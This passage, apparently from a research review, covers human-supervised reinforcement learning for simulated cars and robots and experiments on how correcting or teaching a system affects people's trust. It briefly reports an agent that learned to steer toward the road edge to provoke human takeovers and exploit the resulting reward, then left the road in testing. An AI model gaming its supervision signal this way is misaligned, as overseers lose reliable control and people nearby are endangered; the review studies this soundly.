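Researchers have since combined the human supervisor with automatic protection. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that calculates a risk score from the distance to the nearest hazard, unusual sensor readings and any mismatch between planned and actual steering. If the score is high, the program blends the agent's action with a safer one, for example by limiting its speed, and a person can still override it. The car had 29 violations in training and 0.75 per test drive, and it completed 85% of drives. Its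 ordinary crash figures are nearly the same as those for HACO and HAIM-DRL, so the system's main benefit may be in resisting attacks on the car's sensors and controls, which it was also built to do.

Training under human supervision has also been tried on physical vehicles. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had people use a steering wheel to supervise a simulated car, then applied the method to an unmanned ground vehicle. They describe the training as safe. Counting collisions and near misses on such a vehicle, with and without a supervisor, would give much better evidence than another simulated comparison.

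Researchers can also aim for safe training without measuring harm. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), four people taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. After 20 training flights, drones taught by demonstrations followed by takeovers landed successfully in 90% of tests, compared with 76% for demonstrations alone. Across all the training lengths, they also needed about a third less human data. The study counted landings within half a metre of the platform's centre, so the results are evidence of better performance but don't show how many crashes the takeovers prevented.

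### Where the reduction in crashes came from

The 60-fold reduction in crashes with HACO comes from both shorter training and a lower crash rate. The unsupervised agents trained for 33 times as many steps. HACO crashed about once per 1,000 steps, while SAC with the adjusted penalty crashed about 1.8 times per 1,000 steps. Multiplying 33 by 1.8 gives the factor of 60.

Most of the reduction therefore came from the shorter training. This is still a benefit, because without the supervisor the agent would have needed much longer to learn to drive that well. The per-step comparison probably understates how much the supervisor protected the car, because the SAC figure is an average over a million steps, and an untrained agent presumably crashes more often in its first 30,000 steps than later.

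But this means training-time safety depends on data efficiency. If a better algorithm could learn to drive from 30,000 steps without supervision, it might also crash rarely during training. The comparison also doesn't include a car with a simple automatic brake, which would be a stricter baseline than agents that are penalized only after a crash.

### From a supervised agent to a safe one

The MetaDrive results give little support to the idea that an agent that crashes less under supervision will crash less afterwards. Li and colleagues also trained cars with HG-DAgger and IWR, two methods that copy human takeovers. These cars crashed only 38 and 77 times in training, but 2.38 and 3.39 times per test drive, three to four times as often as HACO. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are large. A good supervisor can keep any of these cars from crashing much during training,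 whatever the car is learning.

An agent can learn to rely on a person taking over. When Li and colleagues removed the part of HACO that discourages takeovers, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. During training this made the person take over, and the learning program gave a high value to what followed. In testing nobody took over, and the car left the road every time. Huang and colleagues found the same behaviour when they removed the corresponding part of their method.

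Crash counts can also mislead in the opposite direction. In another test, Li and colleagues gave the agent the same penalty for every takeover, however close its action was to the person's. The agent learned to stay still. It had 0.42 crashes per test drive, fewer than the full version of HACO, but completed none of the drives. Crash counts should therefore be reported with the share of drives completed.

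Takeovers are also an imprecise signal of danger. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five licensed drivers saw the agent's predicted path on a screen and were told to step in if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. The supervisors in *Q-OIL* mostly stepped in when the robot stopped making progress. An agent that learns from takeovers can't easily distinguish a near-collision from a lane change that the supervisor disliked. It can also learn unwanted habits from the way people intervene. People supervising the HACO agent usually slowed the car down to keep it safe, and the agent ended up driving slowly and giving way too often at junctions.

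Rare dangers are harder still, because they may never occur while the person is there. Short training prevents many crashes, but it also leaves out most unusual situations. Suppose that a child runs into the road once in every 100,000 steps, on average. A training run of 30,000 steps has a 74% chance of never including this, in which case the supervisor can't show the agent what to do. An unsupervised agent trained for a million steps would encounter it about ten times. It might hit the child each time and still not learn to brake, but it would have some relevant experience.

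Testing may not reveal the gap, because a test of 50 drives has a 95% chance of missing a danger that arises once in 1,000 drives. Such a problem can also appear late, as in Road Runner, where the agent discovered its new way of dying millions of frames after the overseer had left. ReQueST partly addresses this by letting people judge simulated dangers without waiting for real ones. But its world model learns from recordings people made, so it may not be able to simulate a child running into the road if the recordings contain nothing similar.

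One driving result does favour the supervised agents. In a second simulator, CARLA, Li and colleagues trained HACO for 8,000 steps in one town and tested it in another. It had 11.8 safety violations per test, compared with 80.8 for PPO after 500,000 steps, and both completed 35% of the drives. Huang and colleagues report 11.3 for their own method, but their PPO figures are identical to those of Li and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't appear to be independent. PPO was also weaker than SAC, the other standard algorithm, in MetaDrive. A test against SAC would show whether the supervisor made the car safer or PPO was a poor choice for the task.

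These studies support the claim that a skilled supervisor can help a simulated car reach about the same level of safety with far fewer crashes during training. This would be valuable for training a physical car. It gives no reason to remove the supervisor sooner. A car that averages 0.79 crashes per drive would crash as many times in 38 unsupervised drives as it did in its entire supervised training.

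### When people report feeling unsafe

A robot can keep its distance from people and still make them uneasy, so some researchers want robots to learn from how safe people feel. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) combines a literature review with a virtual-reality experiment in which the German Aerospace Center tested how to collect such feedback.

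Forty-four people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot brought new crates and took the sorted ones away. They chose a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to say whether the robot had kept enough distance. Twenty-three could answer whenever they liked, while the other 21 had to answer after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt.

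| | Feedback at will | Prompted feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average answers per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Positive answers | 78% | 93% |

People who felt less safe gave more negative feedback, and this link was stronger among those who could give feedback at will than among those who answered on request. The estimated difference was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Feedback at will also seemed to follow the robot's physical closeness to the person somewhat better, though the interval for that difference just included zero.

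The prompts produced more answers without measurably increasing mental effort, but most of the extra answers expressed approval. Judging from the averages, people in the prompted group gave roughly 0.6 negative answers each, compared with about 1.2 in the other group. A robot that learned from prompted answers would get more data but fewer signs of what had made people uncomfortable.

The design of the prompts may partly explain this. They appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve, and not necessarily after it had come too close. The robots also always stopped before a collision, which made it easy to answer that the distance was sufficient. A prompt right after a close pass might work better.

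When feedback is voluntary, silence is hard to interpret, because a worker who says nothing may feel safe or may be too busy to complain. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of the original 48 participants because they gave no feedback, but a robot in a factory would have to work around such people too. The participants also came from the research institute, so they may have been more comfortable around robots than warehouse workers would be.

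The robots in the workshop ran fixed navigation software and did not learn from the answers. The experiment therefore shows which kind of feedback contains more information about perceived safety, but not whether a robot trained on that feedback would make people feel safer or be less likely to hit them.

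## Trust experiments in which people correct a system's errors

Researchers have tested whether giving feedback changes trust by itself, using simple face detectors and text classifiers whose performance doesn't depend on the feedback. The results conflict. Correcting errors lowered trust in a face detector, made no measurable difference in two text tasks and raised trust in a weak email classifier. In related experiments, people were more willing to use a forecasting formula if they could adjust its forecasts.

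### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked people online to review images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and included deliberate mistakes, such as a box around an object or a face with no box. Each person reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30, and 18 of the 90 contained a mistake. The analysis covers 153 people and excludes four who often misjudged whether an image was correctly marked.

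About half of the participants corrected the system's mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. The other participants only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers after the session.

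The researchers also fixed the detector's accuracy in advance, so that over the rounds it rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. In studies of human teams, people had trusted decision-makers more if the decision-makers considered their input and less if they ignored it. Honeycutt and colleagues therefore expected that correcting the detector would raise trust if the detector improved and lower trust if it didn't.

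At the end, people rated three statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers combined the ratings into a trust score:

- The system performs reliably.
- Its outputs are as good as those of a highly competent person.
- It is easy to follow what the system does.

People who had corrected boxes trusted the detector less than markers did, and the difference was statistically significant (F(1,147) = 7.61, where anything above about 3.9 counts as significant). Correcting accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (effect size 0.049), a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen corrector would trust the detector less than a randomly chosen marker about 62% of the time.

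Correctors also gave lower estimates of the detector's accuracy (F = 6.99). Neither difference depended detectably on whether the detector got better or worse, but with about 25 people in each of the six groups, a moderate dependence could have gone undetected. People noticed the changes. Correctors who saw the detector improve agreed more strongly than those who saw constant accuracy that it was using their input correctly. Apparently, people could believe their teaching was working and still trust the system less than people who had not taught it.

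### Why correcting might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them memorable. Participants who only mark images spend about as long on a mistake as on a correct result. Those who correct the system move quickly past the correct images but have to stop at each mistake to delete a box or draw a new one. When these participants answer the questionnaire, the mistakes may come to mind more easily than the far more numerous successes.

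This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure memory. A simple test would have been to ask people afterwards how many mistakes they remembered. Honeycutt and colleagues also mention that people may have found the corrections a nuisance, which could lower their ratings even if they remembered the errors accurately.

If the explanation is right, the drop in trust left it less well calibrated, because both groups saw equally good detectors. Too little trust can be dangerous. Honeycutt and colleagues cite train operators who disabled automatic alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased significantly.

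Correctors drew boxes, believed that the detector was learning from them, and had to wait for its updates. Any of these differences could have affected their trust, and the design does not separate their effects.

### A follow-up with weaker results

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three further experiments by the same researchers. One used the face detector again, with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80%, to separate the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it was learning. Some people corrected boxes and others only marked images. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the detector was updating and others that it wasn't.

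The data for two of these four groups, the correctors who believed in the updates and the markers who didn't, came from the 2020 study. The tests combine these participants with new ones, so the experiment is only partly an independent check.

| Effect of correcting boxes | 2020 study, 153 people | 2026 image experiment, 107 people |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower (F = 7.61) | No significant difference |
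| Estimated accuracy | Lower (F = 6.99) | No significant difference (F = 3.71) |
| Perceived change in accuracy over the rounds | No significant difference | More negative (F = 3.95) |

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, feedback lowered trust in this task, but the paper's trust test found no significant difference. Correcting had a significant effect only on how people thought the detector had changed, and that effect barely passed the threshold of about 3.93. In 2020, correcting had significantly affected two other measures but not this one, and neither of those effects was significant in the 2026 paper.

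The new result makes the claim that correcting a system's errors lowers trust much less secure than the 2020 result alone suggests. It doesn't refute the 2020 result, because an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect on trust as large as the one found in 2020 more than a third of the time.

Believing that the face detector was learning had no detectable effect on any measure. By contrast, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people often avoid algorithms because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this avoidance. The face detector may have been a poor test of that idea because its accuracy never rose, so people who were told it was learning saw no evidence of it.

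### Two text tasks and the explanation by subjectivity

The other two experiments replaced the images with passages from history and computer science textbooks. A real but deliberately flawed classifier decided which subject each passage came from and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. Its accuracy was 80% in each of three rounds of 15 passages. Honeycutt and colleagues compared three groups:

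- People in the group without feedback reviewed the results for what they believed was quality control.
- People in the decision group corrected the classifier's choice of subject and rated how relevant its five words were.
- People in the explanation group also changed the list of words to the ones they considered most relevant.

Both feedback groups believed that the classifier was learning from them, although it never changed. The level of feedback had no significant effect on trust among 144 online workers (F = 0.85) or 94 computing students (F = 1.51). It had no significant effect on estimated accuracy either. The figures printed with the students' trust test imply 104 people, so the test seems to include ten whom the researchers had excluded elsewhere. Each group had about 48 people in the online experiment and 31 in the student experiment, too few to reliably detect an effect as small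 as the one in 2020.

Although neither system's accuracy changed, people in all groups thought the text classifier became more accurate over the rounds, whereas people reviewing the faces thought the detector became less accurate. Rearranging the passages for the students didn't remove the effect, so the order of the passages can't explain it.

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the contrast arises because one task is more subjective than the other. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means fixing an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system their own judgment.

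However, this explanation relies on comparing separate experiments that differed in many ways. The text task had fewer and slower items, and it showed people some of the reasons for each decision. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control subjectivity directly and that showing these reasons may have contributed. The decision group's results also fit their account poorly, because the subject of a passage is as objective as the position of a face, yet correcting it didn't measurably lower trust.

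Memorable errors may explain the results of both tasks without reference to subjectivity. When there are only two possible subjects, correcting a wrong answer takes hardly more effort than noticing it. Choosing better words takes effort, but people could do that for correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Only the image task limited the extra work to the system's mistakes. An experiment could test this explanation by having people do equally laborious work on correct images, such as tracing the outline of each box.

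### When people can adjust a forecast

Before any of these experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it does better than the person would.

Participants in the experiments forecast how real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. They also knew that a statistical model's forecasts were available and were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, most participants had to choose between using the model and relying entirely on their own judgment. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

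| Changes allowed | Chose the model, study 1 (288 people) | Chose the model, study 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People seem to have wanted some control over the model's forecasts, but not necessarily much. Letting them change each forecast by up to two percentiles raised use of the model almost as much as letting them change it by up to ten, though two percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5. Those limited to two percentiles didn't use all of this freedom, and changed the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

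These people chose before they had adjusted anything, so the result concerns the effect of being promised control, not of making corrections. A third study, with 818 people, came closer to testing the effect of making corrections. Some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for ten more students. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. Those who had been able to adjust also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves.

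This seems to be the opposite of the face detector result, but Dietvorst and colleagues point out a flaw in comparing people who could adjust the model's forecasts with people who had to accept them. Those who had to accept the forecasts made none of their own, so they never learned how inaccurate their own judgment was. The adjusters at least saw the results of forecasts they had helped to make.

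Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) count the forecasting experiments among those with subjective feedback. That seems wrong, because every student had an actual test result. The important difference may be that people didn't know the result when they adjusted a forecast. Someone who moves a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 65th may feel that they have improved it, whereas someone who deletes a box the system mistakenly drew around a lamp has just seen the system fail.

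People also want control over forecasts made by another person. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's. Letting participants adjust the person's forecasts raised use from 21% to 41%, about as much as the rise from 46% to 69% for the algorithm. This suggests that people like having a say in the result, whether or not they trust the source more.

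Later studies have mostly reproduced the effect. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to forecast bicycle rentals. When people could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) only partly confirmed the original finding. The study also gave people a say in how the model was built, which is closer to training. People were more willing to use the model when they chose its learning algorithm, but not when they chose which facts it used.

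Being able to correct an algorithm can make people more willing to use it, but doesn't always improve their decisions. In an experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) found that the chance to monitor and adjust recommendations raised the preference for an algorithm over an equally accurate person by 7 percentage points. But people intervened less often with the least accurate recommendations, and the final decisions were less accurate than when people delegated the decisions completely to the algorithm.

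In Dietvorst's experiments, and in those that only let people adjust the output, the model never learned from the changes. These experiments studied people supervising a finished system, and they show that giving people control can increase their reliance on it even when their changes do not train it.

### Feedback on a weak and a strong classifier

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied both feedback and explanations in each of two experiments. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's email and reviewed a classifier that labelled 20 messages as about hockey or baseball. In one experiment, with 178 people, the classifier had learned from 16 emails and labelled 15 of the 20 messages correctly. In the other, with 180 people, it had learned from 200 emails and labelled 18 correctly.

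One group gave the classifier no feedback, a second confirmed or corrected its labels, and a third told it which three words best identified the sport. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had most influenced the classifier. Everyone told the researchers the right label for each email, so even those who gave the classifier no feedback had to notice its mistakes. The classifier did not change during the session, but people who gave feedback believed it would update after the 20 emails.

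With the weak classifier, both kinds of feedback raised trust compared with no feedback (F(2,172) = 4.27). Explanations lowered trust (F(1,172) = 14.57), probably because the highlights often fell on words that had little to do with either sport. With the strong classifier, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear overall effect, but the two interacted. People who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who had neither the task nor an explanation.

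These results conflict with the 2020 face-detector study, though less than they first appear to. Like the people who corrected boxes, those who named words for the weak classifier rated its accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback did, but they trusted it more. The trust question was whether they would trust the model to sort their boss's emails, which prompts people to think about future use, whereas the statements about the face detector concerned its present performance. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the classifier to get an email right that it had previously got wrong, compared with 53% of the others. They may have thought poorly of the current classifier but trusted the improved version they expected.

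That expectation was reasonable. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied each person's feedback, the weak classifier's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% on average with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. The strong classifier had little room to improve and gained at most 1.4 percentage points. This may be why feedback did not raise trust in it, even though people who suggested words still expected it to get better.

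*When AI moderates online content* (2022) reports that letting users give feedback to a moderation algorithm increased their trust by giving them a greater sense of agency. This result is closer to those of the forecasting experiments than to those of the face detector experiments.

### From classifiers to acting agents

None of these systems acted in the world. A wrong box on an image harms nobody and doesn't affect the next image, while a robot arm that misses a socket has to continue from wherever it ends up. Someone who takes over from the arm may vividly remember the failure, or may remember that they prevented it. The experiments with images and emails can't show which memory would affect trust more.

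People in the experiments by Honeycutt and by Smith-Renner also could not see the effect of a particular correction. This was true even for the face detector that improved, because its later rounds contained different images. By contrast, a person who teaches a robot to recover from a jam can watch it recover on its own ten minutes later.

The sessions were also short, with average times of 11 to 24 minutes in the experiments by Honeycutt and by Smith-Renner, whereas an operator may supervise a robot arm for several hours. Participants had to give feedback on every item, and Honeycutt and colleagues note that voluntary feedback might affect trust differently. People who choose when to give feedback can ignore small mistakes, which would make correcting less tedious, but they might then spend the whole session on the worst ones.

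Questionnaire answers may not predict how closely people would supervise an agent either. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students consulted helpful, unhelpful or mixed AI advisers without learning whether the advice had been right. Their ratings of the advisers differed somewhat, but their reliance on the advice did not change systematically over repeated conversations. In a companion experiment, participants learned the outcomes, and their reliance on the different advisers diverged. People who correct a face detector can see its mistakes, so their reliance might well change too. But Honeycutt and colleagues never let participants choose between checking the next image and leaving the detector to work alone.

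## Trust experiments in which people teach a robot or agent

In experiments where people teach a robot and can watch it act on their corrections, trust generally rises when the robot does better and falls when it does worse. Results conflict on whether people place more trust in a robot they have taught than in an equally good one they haven't.

### Teaching a robot or supervising it

In a 2023 experiment by Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle of Brown University, 220 people taught a simulated robot over 15 trials, and their trust followed its progress from trial to trial. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that teachers choose between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it has done, based on its latest performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. A robot that loses its teacher's trust may therefore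 start to receive a different kind of feedback.

Everyone in that experiment taught, so it can't show whether teaching itself affects trust. *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (Chi and Malle, 2024) tested this by randomly assigning people either to teach a virtual robot or only to supervise it. The robot was learning how to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The researchers controlled its progress so that over 15 trials it went from making many mistakes to almost none.

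Teachers lost less trust than supervisors when the robot made early mistakes. They also came to trust it more on additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement. This was true even when the robot learned slowly.

Given the random assignment and controlled progress, the difference in trust must come from the roles. But teachers also have more to do than supervisors and may pay closer attention, so the cause could be activity or attention rather than the belief that they are teaching.

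It's also unclear which group judged the robot better. The robot was unreliable in the early trials, so the supervisors, who lost more trust, may have judged it more accurately then. By the end it made almost no mistakes, so high trust was reasonable. But the teachers were wrong to take credit for the improvement, because the researchers had determined it in advance.

### A robot that someone else trained

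Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, made a similar comparison with a physical robot and found no effect on trust. The experiment, part of a doctoral thesis, involved 143 adults at Bielefeld University and a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot learned to recognise circles, squares and triangles. It pointed at one of two shapes and named it, then received a rating of right or wrong. After about 15 rounds it had learned the task. Tarakli randomly divided the participants into four groups:

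- 35 people taught the robot themselves.
- 33 people watched the experimenter teach it.
- 38 people heard that the robot had learned about shapes, but didn't see it happen.
- 37 people heard nothing about its training.

The last two groups played a memory game while the others taught or watched. All four groups then filled in a questionnaire that measured cognitive trust, which concerns the robot's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which concerns warmth and a sense of emotional closeness.

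Next, everyone played a card game alongside the robot. They had 30 seconds to memorise one rule for the order of the shapes and another for the order of the colours. They then had to work out which hidden cards came next. After each answer, the robot gave its own, and the person could change theirs. The robot's answers followed the same script for everyone. It used a different colour rule from the one people had memorised, so some of its colours were wrong. People rated how confident they were in each of its suggestions.

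| Average rating, seven-point scale | Taught | Watched | Were told | Knew nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.02 | 4.24 |
| Affective trust | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.11 | 4.57 |
| Confidence in the robot's shapes | 5.61 | 5.57 | 5.33 | 5.91 |
| Confidence in the robot's colours | 3.93 | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4.42 |

The people who knew nothing about the robot's training gave the highest average rating on every measure, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

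The fairest comparison is between teachers and watchers, because both groups had seen the robot learn. The teachers' cognitive trust was 0.11 points higher. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher, and that upper limit is a little over half a standard deviation. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

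The teaching was also brief, and Tarakli points out that teachers mostly followed instructions to teach the robot the correct answers and made no real choices about what it should learn. Someone who spends weeks teaching a robot to tidy the kitchen in a particular way might feel differently about the robot.

Two other studies included a robot that learned without human teaching. *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, by Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, compared four ways for a home-care robot to acquire a skill: downloading a finished program, reinforcement learning alone, reinforcement learning with human input, and learning from demonstrations. Trust depended more on how successful people thought the robot was than on how it had learned, according to Tarakli and Di Nuovo's summary in *User Perception of Teachable Robots* (2023).

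Tarakli and Di Nuovo then showed 138 people videos of a small robot that downloaded its program or learned from an experimenter, who either rated its actions or chose between pairs of clips. In all three versions, the robot ended up performing equally well. People found the robot that learned from ratings more responsive than the one that downloaded its program, but they rated the robot about equally intelligent and likeable across the versions. The study didn't measure trust, and its participants only watched, so it provides little evidence about the experience of teaching.

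### When the robot makes mistakes or forgets

Teachers can also lose trust quickly. Aliasghari (2021), in *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, studied whether teachers overlook a small mistake by a robot that has already improved greatly. First, 173 people rated the seriousness of errors a robot could make while preparing food. Another 139 then took part in an online experiment that gave them the experience of teaching such robots.

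Participants' opinion of the robots rose as the robots got better at the task. Large errors damaged trust more than small ones, but even a small error could reduce it significantly. How strongly people reacted was related to their personality.

This seems to conflict with the resilience of Chi and Malle's teachers, but the errors came at different stages. A teacher expects a beginner to make mistakes, and may take them as a reason to keep teaching. A mistake after the robot has apparently learned the task suggests that it hasn't learned it as well as it seemed to. An experiment could test this explanation by having the robot make the same error early for some teachers and late for others. It would also need a group of onlookers to show whether teachers are more or less forgiving than other people, because all of Aliasghari's participants acted as teachers.

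Trust can also decline over a longer period. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 60 people each came to five sessions to teach objects to a mobile robot with an arm and then test whether it recognised them. The study compared three learning programs designed to limit forgetting, in which a neural network loses its ability to recognise old objects as it learns new ones.

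When the robot forgot objects that people had already taught it, their ratings of its trustworthiness, competence and usability fell significantly over the sessions. They didn't find the teaching any more or less demanding over time. The decline in trust was justified, since the robot was losing skills.

The participants didn't find the robot very trustworthy in any session or with any of the three programs. Repeated teaching is evidently not enough to build trust in a robot that performs unreliably. This matters for household robots, whose owners would have to keep teaching them for months.

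### Why teaching and correcting give different results

Chi and Malle's teachers trusted their robot more than supervisors did, whereas in the 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected a face detector trusted it less than people who only marked its results. Chi and Malle's robot visibly improved, and the evidence on robots that improve or forget shows that visible progress affects trust, but it doesn't explain why teachers and onlookers differ. Chi and Malle's supervisors saw a robot make the same kind of progress and still trusted it less. In Tarakli's experiment, the two groups that saw the NAO learn trusted it no more than the two that didn't. In the face detector experiment, the effect of correcting the detector on trust wasn't detectably different when the detector improved.

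Another possibility is that teachers trust a robot more because they feel partly responsible for its success. This explanation would at least apply to teachers and not to onlookers, and Chi and Malle's teachers did take more credit. Credit and trust increased together, but the study doesn't show that taking credit caused the extra trust.

Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024) tested a related idea in *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*. They expected that training an agent would increase people's psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". About 350 people spent up to 20 minutes training agents to play Tetris with the rating method TAMER, pressing one key to encourage a move and another to discourage it. Each person trained one agent for the ordinary game and another for a version in which players clear columns instead of rows.

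Before training an agent, people rated how trustworthy they found AI in general, from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they rated their own agent. They also said whether they would rather use their own agent or a pre-trained one, which the researchers took as a sign of ownership.

| Average change in trust rating | Ordinary game | Column version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their own agent | +1.24 | +0.70 |
| Preferred a pre-trained agent | +0.53 | −0.41 |

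People who preferred their own agent had larger gains in trust. Satisfaction with the agent's performance also correlated with gains in trust, at 0.50 for the ordinary game and 0.66 for the column version.

These figures don't show that training an agent increases trust in it. The first question was about AI in general and the second about a program that plays Tetris, and someone can easily distrust AI but trust such a program. The analysis also has no group that used an agent trained by somebody else. Preferring an agent may also be a result of trusting it rather than a cause.

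Tarakli measured ownership more directly, and the results count against this explanation. Teachers felt they had invested more in the robot (3.10, compared with 2.06 for watchers and about 1.5 for the other groups). But they felt hardly any ownership, averaging 1.55 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the other groups. Across all participants, those who felt more ownership did have more cognitive trust, but ownership accounted for only 11% of the variation in trust. Some people may simply be more positive about robots and give higher ratings on both questions.

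Honeycutt and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that fixing obvious errors lowers trust but adapting a system to one's own judgment doesn't. Tarakli's result fits this poorly, because people who corrected the robot trusted it about as much as those who watched, even though whether a robot has pointed at a circle is as clear-cut as whether a box contains a face. In Chi and Malle's study, appropriate behaviour in a hospital left more room for opinion, but the robot also made mistakes that people had to recognise.

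There is some evidence that adapting a system to personal taste increases trust. Dalangin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who customised a robot felt more ownership and more affective trust. Customising a robot involves choosing what one likes, which Tarakli's teachers couldn't do. If this is the important difference, a robot that learns how its owner wants the table set should gain more trust than one that learns to tell plates from bowls, even if both learn equally well. None of these experiments made that comparison.

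A simpler difference is that redrawing boxes for the face detector took more tedious work than the 15 or so simple ratings that Tarakli's teachers gave. If tedium lowers trust, trust should also fall when people spend several hours teaching a robot with an awkward controller, as operators do in some of the experiments on physical robots. Experimenters could test this by having two groups correct the same errors, one with a single click and the other by a laborious method.

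Of these influences, the robot's visible performance affects trust most consistently. The effect of teaching the robot is less certain and may depend on the task.

### Higher trust and better-calibrated trust

Teachers see many of a robot's failures, so they may know its limits better than other people do. Tarakli's card game provides tentative evidence for this. All four groups were rightly more confident in how the robot handled shapes than colours, and the gap was largest among the teachers, at 1.7 points compared with 1.0 to 1.5 in the other groups. But Tarakli didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance, and the teachers had the advantage of knowing that they had taught the robot only shapes.

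Other results suggest that learning can make a robot look better than it is. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2016) found in *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* that people preferred to interact with a robot that learned and rated it as more capable, even when it performed worse. The researchers present this as a reason to give robots the ability to learn, but it is also a warning about trust calibration, because people who overrate a robot may check its work too rarely.

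In the Tetris study, gains in trust were not measurably related to the points the agents scored when they later played without their trainers. This is weaker evidence of poorly calibrated trust than it seems, because Dalangin and colleagues designed the system so that nearly all users would end up with a similar agent, and a relationship with performance is hard to detect when performance varies little. People did seem to notice larger differences, since their trust rose less, or fell, in the column version of the game, for which the agent was less well designed.

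People teaching a robot can calibrate their trust in it only if they can tell whether their feedback helped. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people online. The agent moved around a grid. It scored 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for each step. People watched it play and marked any move they would have made differently.

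The program then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several similar, pre-trained policies agreed most often with the person's corrections. The feedback therefore selected a policy instead of training one, but to the participants it worked like teaching. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent better or worse. After each of five rounds, most participants saw the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep. What they saw depended on their group:

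- **Same board.** Both policies played on the board where the person had given feedback.
- **Random board.** Both policies played on a board picked at random from a set of 18.
- **Contrast board.** Both policies played on a board where their scores differed the most.
- **No demonstration.** The program announced the update and adopted it automatically.

In the group without a demonstration, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board, but only 65% improved its average score over all 18 boards. So some feedback fixed the problem the person had seen but caused new ones on other boards.

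When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the same board rejected it 42.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. People who saw the contrast board rejected such updates 72.7% of the time.

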